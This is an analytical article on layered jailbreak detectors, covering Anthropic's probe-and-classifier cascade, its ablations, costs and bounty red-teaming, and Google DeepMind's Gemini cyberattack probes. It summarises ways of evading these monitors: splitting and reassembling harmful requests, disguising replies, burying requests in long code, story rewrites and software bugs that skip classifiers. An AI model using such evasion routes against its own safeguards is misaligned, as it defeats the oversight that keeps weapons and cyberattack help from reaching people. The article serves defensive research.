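benign prompts flagged: 999,900 × 0.034 ≈ 34,000

Only about one flagged prompt in 460 would be malicious. For half of the flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.007 percent. None of the tests described so far measured a rate near that. A test with 100 benign prompts can't measure one that low, because a single false alarm makes the rate 1 percent.

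When attacks are rare, a second detector can reduce the number of benign prompts refused. Suppose a classifier checks all 34,000 flagged prompts, confirming 90 percent of the malicious ones and wrongly confirming 1 percent of the benign ones. The service would then refuse about 67 malicious prompts and 340 benign ones. This assumes that the two detectors make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both tend to flag the same benign prompts.

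When detectors run in sequence, the one that needs the least computation should come first because it has to screen every prompt. If a probe passed 5 percent of prompts to Gradient Cuff, the extra computation per prompt would still average more than that needed to generate five replies. Passing the same share to Llama Guard 2 would add about 2 percent to the computation needed for a reply.

### From text classifiers to probes at Anthropic

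*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a cascade of this kind that Anthropic built to protect its Claude models. The system looks only for requests related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

Anthropic's earlier system used two separate language models as classifiers, one for prompts and one for replies. Their training data came from a "constitution", a written set of rules about what users may ask. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the earlier system reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86 to 4.4 percent. It also increased computing costs by 23.7 percent and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

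Further testing revealed two ways around the earlier classifiers. Attackers could scatter a harmful request among harmless material and have the model reassemble it, or have the model disguise its answer to look harmless without the prompt. Both methods exploited a gap in coverage, since neither classifier examined the whole exchange. They also made the model less capable. Claude Opus 4 correctly answered 74.2 percent of the questions in GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science, but only 32.3 and 49 percent under two of these attacks.

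Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the two classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the prompt as the model writes and can stop the reply partway through. It needed 50 percent more computation than the earlier system, so they looked for ways to screen the same text with less computation.

In a 2025 study at Anthropic, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2 percent the size of the protected model. The probes added almost no computation and also worked as the first stage of a cascade.

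### Training a probe to follow a reply

At every token, the probe in Constitutional Classifiers++ joins the activations from all layers into one long vector and computes a weighted sum z, known as a logit. Even with all layers included, the probe takes little computation. For a 27-billion-parameter model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

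Each training label applies to a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin with several harmless sentences. Ordinary training would push the probe to score those sentences as harmful too. The probe could then flag other conversations that begin the same way.

Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training. The first is to average the logits over a sliding window of M tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M

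The method averages the logits of the last M = 16 tokens. If one token has a logit of 8 and the 15 before it have logits of −2, the last token alone would score 0.9997, indicating near-certain harm, but the average logit is −1.375, which gives a score of 0.20. One odd word is therefore unlikely to stop a harmless reply, though a sustained run of suspicious tokens still can. In production, the system uses an exponential moving average instead, which is easier to run because it stores only one number.

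The second change is to give more weight to the positions where the probe is most confident of harm:

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = e^(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ e^(z̄ₛ/τ)

Here y is the label of the exchange, BCE is the usual loss for logistic regression, and τ, which was 1, controls how much more weight high logits get.

Suppose the averaged logits at three positions are −2, 0 and 3. Their weights are 0.006, 0.047 and 0.947, so the last position dominates. The table compares the weighted loss with an ordinary average over the three positions.

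| True label | Ordinary average | Weighted loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful exchange | 0.96 | 0.09 |
| Harmless exchange | 1.29 | 2.92 |

The penalty for scoring the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless is almost zero if the probe is right at the last position, but the penalty for one confident mistake on a harmless exchange is large. This matches how the system works in practice, since one high score is enough to interrupt a reply.

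### What the ablations found

Cunningham and colleagues tested variants of a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 to see which design choices mattered. They used about 7,000 exchanges in which red-teamers, people paid to attack the system, had tried to obtain harmful information. The training data contained no exchanges from these red-teamers. The researchers set each detector's threshold so that it would refuse 0.1 percent of WildChat conversations.

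The probe worked best when it read all layers, with an attack success rate of about 1.4 percent, and the rate rose as it read fewer layers. This comparison is the clearest evidence so far that reading several layers can improve a probe, because it changed only the number of layers. Averaging the logits and weighting the loss each helped, and using both helped most. A window of about 16 tokens worked better than a much shorter or longer one.

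The probe did better than a small external classifier and almost as well as a larger one fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5. But it flagged more of the harmless scientific requests, which matters because this system is most likely to inconvenience chemistry students and biologists.

Averaging the logits of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either one alone or combining the two external classifiers. The probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than the other external classifier's scores did, so the probe seems to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues used the test data to choose the best weights for each pair, which makes the results slightly optimistic, but equal weights were close to optimal for the probe and the Haiku classifier.

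The ablations show that a probe can detect attacks from red-teamers whose work was not in its training data. They don't measure how easily someone could deliberately evade the probe, because the red-teamers had aimed their attacks at earlier systems.

### Two stages and their cost

In the finished system, the probe reads every prompt and reply. If its score is low, the model continues writing. If the score exceeds a threshold, the Haiku classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their logits:

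z = 0.55 · z(probe) + 0.45 · z(classifier)

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25. With a threshold of zero, the reply would continue. The first threshold can be fairly low because crossing it uses some computation but doesn't interrupt the user.

Cunningham and colleagues tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of the traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05 percent. At these rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals, so the second stage clears about 99 percent of the exchanges it checks.

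The table compares this system with its predecessors at Anthropic. A "serious attack" is one that got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Relative computing cost | Production traffic refused | Serious attacks found | Red-team queries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100 | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 |
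| Two external classifiers in a cascade | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 |

The paper's claim of a 40-fold reduction in compute is based on comparing the last system with the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. Compared with the separate classifiers, the reduction is about 29-fold. The probe accounts for only part of the reduction, because the cascade without a probe had already cut compute by a factor of 5.4, largely through a newer classifier and more efficient software.

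Replacing the first external classifier with a probe cut compute by a further factor of eight. If running the Haiku classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the older cascade used about 0.33 on its first stage and 0.10 on the 10 percent of traffic it escalated, for a total of 0.43. The new cascade uses almost nothing on the probe and 0.055 on escalated traffic.

Anthropic estimates that the system would add about 1 percent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4. The percentage would be higher for a developer with a much smaller model, because the Haiku classifier would cost the same while the model would cost less to run.

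### What the 0.05 percent means

Anthropic describes 0.05 percent as the refusal rate on harmless queries, an 87 percent drop from the original system. But the paper defines it as the share of all queries that the system refuses. Some of the refused queries may have been malicious, so the false positive rate could be lower than 0.05 percent. The traffic was not labeled, so the number of correct refusals is unknown.

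The 87 percent drop in refusals also depends on the baseline, which is the 0.38 percent reported for the original system. The new system refused 0.05 percent of traffic, about 32 percent less than the 0.073 percent refused by Anthropic's later version of the original. The exchange classifier and the cascade without a probe refused slightly less traffic than the new system. Those refusal rates come from each system's first week of deployment, so changes in the traffic may explain some of the difference.

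The test was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without blocking it. This gives much better evidence of the number of flags than a test on 100 chat queries. It can't show how users would respond to refusals, for instance by rewording a harmless question or testing which prompts get through.

Anthropic's system has a flag rate of 0.05 percent, far below Gradient Cuff's 3.4 percent, but it only has to detect a few dangerous subjects that seldom come up in ordinary conversation. A detector for every kind of harmful request would have to classify many more borderline cases.

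### Over 1,700 hours of red-teaming

Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the probe system. They sought a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get answers to all eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Anthropic offered up to $35,000 for the best attacks. Cunningham and colleagues report that nobody found a universal jailbreak. The one serious attack took 30 hours to develop.

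This is a much more demanding test than a fixed set of jailbreaks, since people could adjust their attacks after every refusal. But they had no access to Claude's weights, so they couldn't compute gradients to lower the probe's score the way attackers did in the tests of HiddenDetect and the Hidden State Filter.

The evidence that the new system is more robust than the old ones is weaker than it looks in the table. If the new system were as vulnerable per query as the separate classifiers, the expected number of serious attacks in 198,000 queries would be 3.7. Given 14 serious attacks across the two systems, the chance of finding one or none in the new system would be about 15 percent. At the per-query rate of the cascade without a probe, the expected number would be 1.7. These calculations, which are not in the paper, assume that each query is an independent attempt. Red-teamers build on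 what they learn, so the real uncertainty is larger.

The tested systems also protected different Claude models, and Anthropic changed half of the test questions and increased the rewards before testing the two cascades. Higher rewards and clearer instructions may have made the later red-teamers more effective, in which case the comparison would understate the new system's advantage.

Participants in the bounty program also found no universal jailbreak for the cascade without a probe. Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert red-teamers outside the program later found one, although it took substantial effort and automated tools. The probe system could likewise have a universal jailbreak that the bounty participants missed but a more capable attacker could find.

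The red-teamers were mostly outsiders recruited through a bounty program that the security company HackerOne helped run. But Anthropic chose the questions, set the scoring rules and published the results, so this was only partly an outside check. The paper also thanks the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the research group FAR.AI for red-teaming "various versions" of the system, but it doesn't report which versions they tested or what they found.

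Anthropic also says that probes are harder to fool than the model itself because an attacker can't easily manipulate the model's internal representations. The red-teaming results are consistent with this for attackers who see only the model's replies, but they don't show how much the probe contributed, because every refusal also involved the Haiku classifier.

An attacker may not need to fool the probe, because Cunningham and colleagues found during testing that bugs in the surrounding software could also create effective jailbreaks. If a bug lets some exchanges skip the classifier, even an accurate classifier won't catch attacks in them. The researchers recommend testing the whole system as users will encounter it, as well as the classifiers.

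### Probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind developed a similar design for a different threat. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to recognize requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to detect because attackers and defenders ask similar questions. For example, someone checking their own code for a vulnerability may use the same words as someone who wants to exploit it.

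*AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a monthly review of research, notes that the two companies independently arrived at using probes that need little compute to screen all traffic and models that need more to check suspicious cases. One important difference is that the Gemini probes in the study process only prompts, so they would miss an exchange that becomes recognizably harmful only in the reply, such as one where the model assembles a hidden request.

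The main problem for Kramár and colleagues was the length of prompts. Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens, and an attacker can hide a short request in a large collection of code. The two simple ways of pooling tokens, averaging and taking the maximum, work badly at this length. A 50-token request makes up less than 0.006 percent of the average over a 900,000-token prompt. If the maximum is used instead, any one of the 900,000 tokens in a harmless prompt can cause a false alarm.

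Training directly on long prompts helped, but it required 22 times the computing resources of training on short ones, partly because the activations didn't fit in the processors' fast memory.

The probe they selected is a compromise between the average and the maximum. It passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes a weighted average over every window of ten consecutive tokens:

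v̄ₜ = Σⱼ αⱼvⱼ / Σⱼ αⱼ

where vⱼ is the score of token j, αⱼ is a learned weight that depends on the token's activation, and the sums run over the ten tokens ending at t. The highest window average becomes the score for the prompt. A short harmful passage can raise the score even in a very long prompt, while a single odd token usually has less effect than it would on a plain maximum. The neural network means that this is no longer a linear probe, but it still costs very little to run.

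The table compares it with simpler probes and with Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify each prompt. All figures are error rates in percent. The long prompts are real coding queries or harmful requests with large amounts of code added, and the rewritten attacks are stories that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote to disguise harmful requests.

| Detector | Short coding prompts flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Rewritten attacks missed |
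| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.1 | 13.5 | 8.7 | 20.7 |
| Selected probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 26.3 | 2.4 | 42.5 |
| Attention probe without windows | 0.3 | 0.0 | 87.9 | 35.9 | 2.4 | 43.4 |
| Linear probe, average | 1.1 | 0.5 | 99.1 | 63.3 | 70.5 | 47.6 |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.0 | 13.6 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 14.2 |

The plain average missed almost every long attack. The maximum of a moving average caught nearly all of them, but it also flagged one in seven long harmless prompts and 75 percent of harmless conversations about security. The selected probe avoids both extremes, though none of these detectors was best on every kind of prompt.

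Kramár and colleagues' moving-average probe resembles Anthropic's, but its poor false positive rates may not apply to Anthropic's probe, because Kramár and colleagues read one middle layer and trained on plain averages, without Anthropic's weighted loss.

The paper slightly overstates how well its probes compare with language models. One version of the windowed probe outperforms every language model tested, according to the paper, but in the main results the best probe has a weighted error of 2.38 percent, compared with 2.04 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.21 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This error counts false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as heavily as missed attacks. The margins of error are wide, so the paper's other description, "comparable performance", is fairer. The probe's performance is still impressive at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost.

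The two detectors can be combined in a cascade, where the probe decides the clear cases and Gemini 2.5 Flash handles those with intermediate scores. With about 8 percent of prompts going to Flash, the measured error was lower than for either detector alone, though most of the error bars overlap. Kramár and colleagues put the cost at roughly 2 percent of running Flash on every prompt. This may be lower than the 8 percent share of prompts because those sent to Flash were shorter than average.

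The system for Gemini can flag a prompt on a very high probe score alone, while Anthropic's always consults the second classifier before it refuses. The second classifier can clear harmless prompts that the probe flagged by mistake, but an attacker whose prompt was flagged might also get through by evading the classifier.

The rewritten attacks remain a serious weakness. The selected probe missed 42.5 percent of them and Flash missed 20.7 percent, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each story in one attempt without feedback from the detector. Kramár and colleagues also tried a more elaborate attack that used failed attempts to improve later ones, but it was not significantly better. They acknowledge that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks.

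The paper says its findings informed the deployment of probes in versions of Gemini that the public uses. This is a company's statement about its own product, and the paper gives no flag rates or counts of intercepted attacks from that deployment. The benign test prompts include real traffic, so the false positive rates are more relevant to production than those from most academic tests. But flagging 0.7 percent of short coding prompts would mean 7,000 flags per million, so an operator would still need the second stage.
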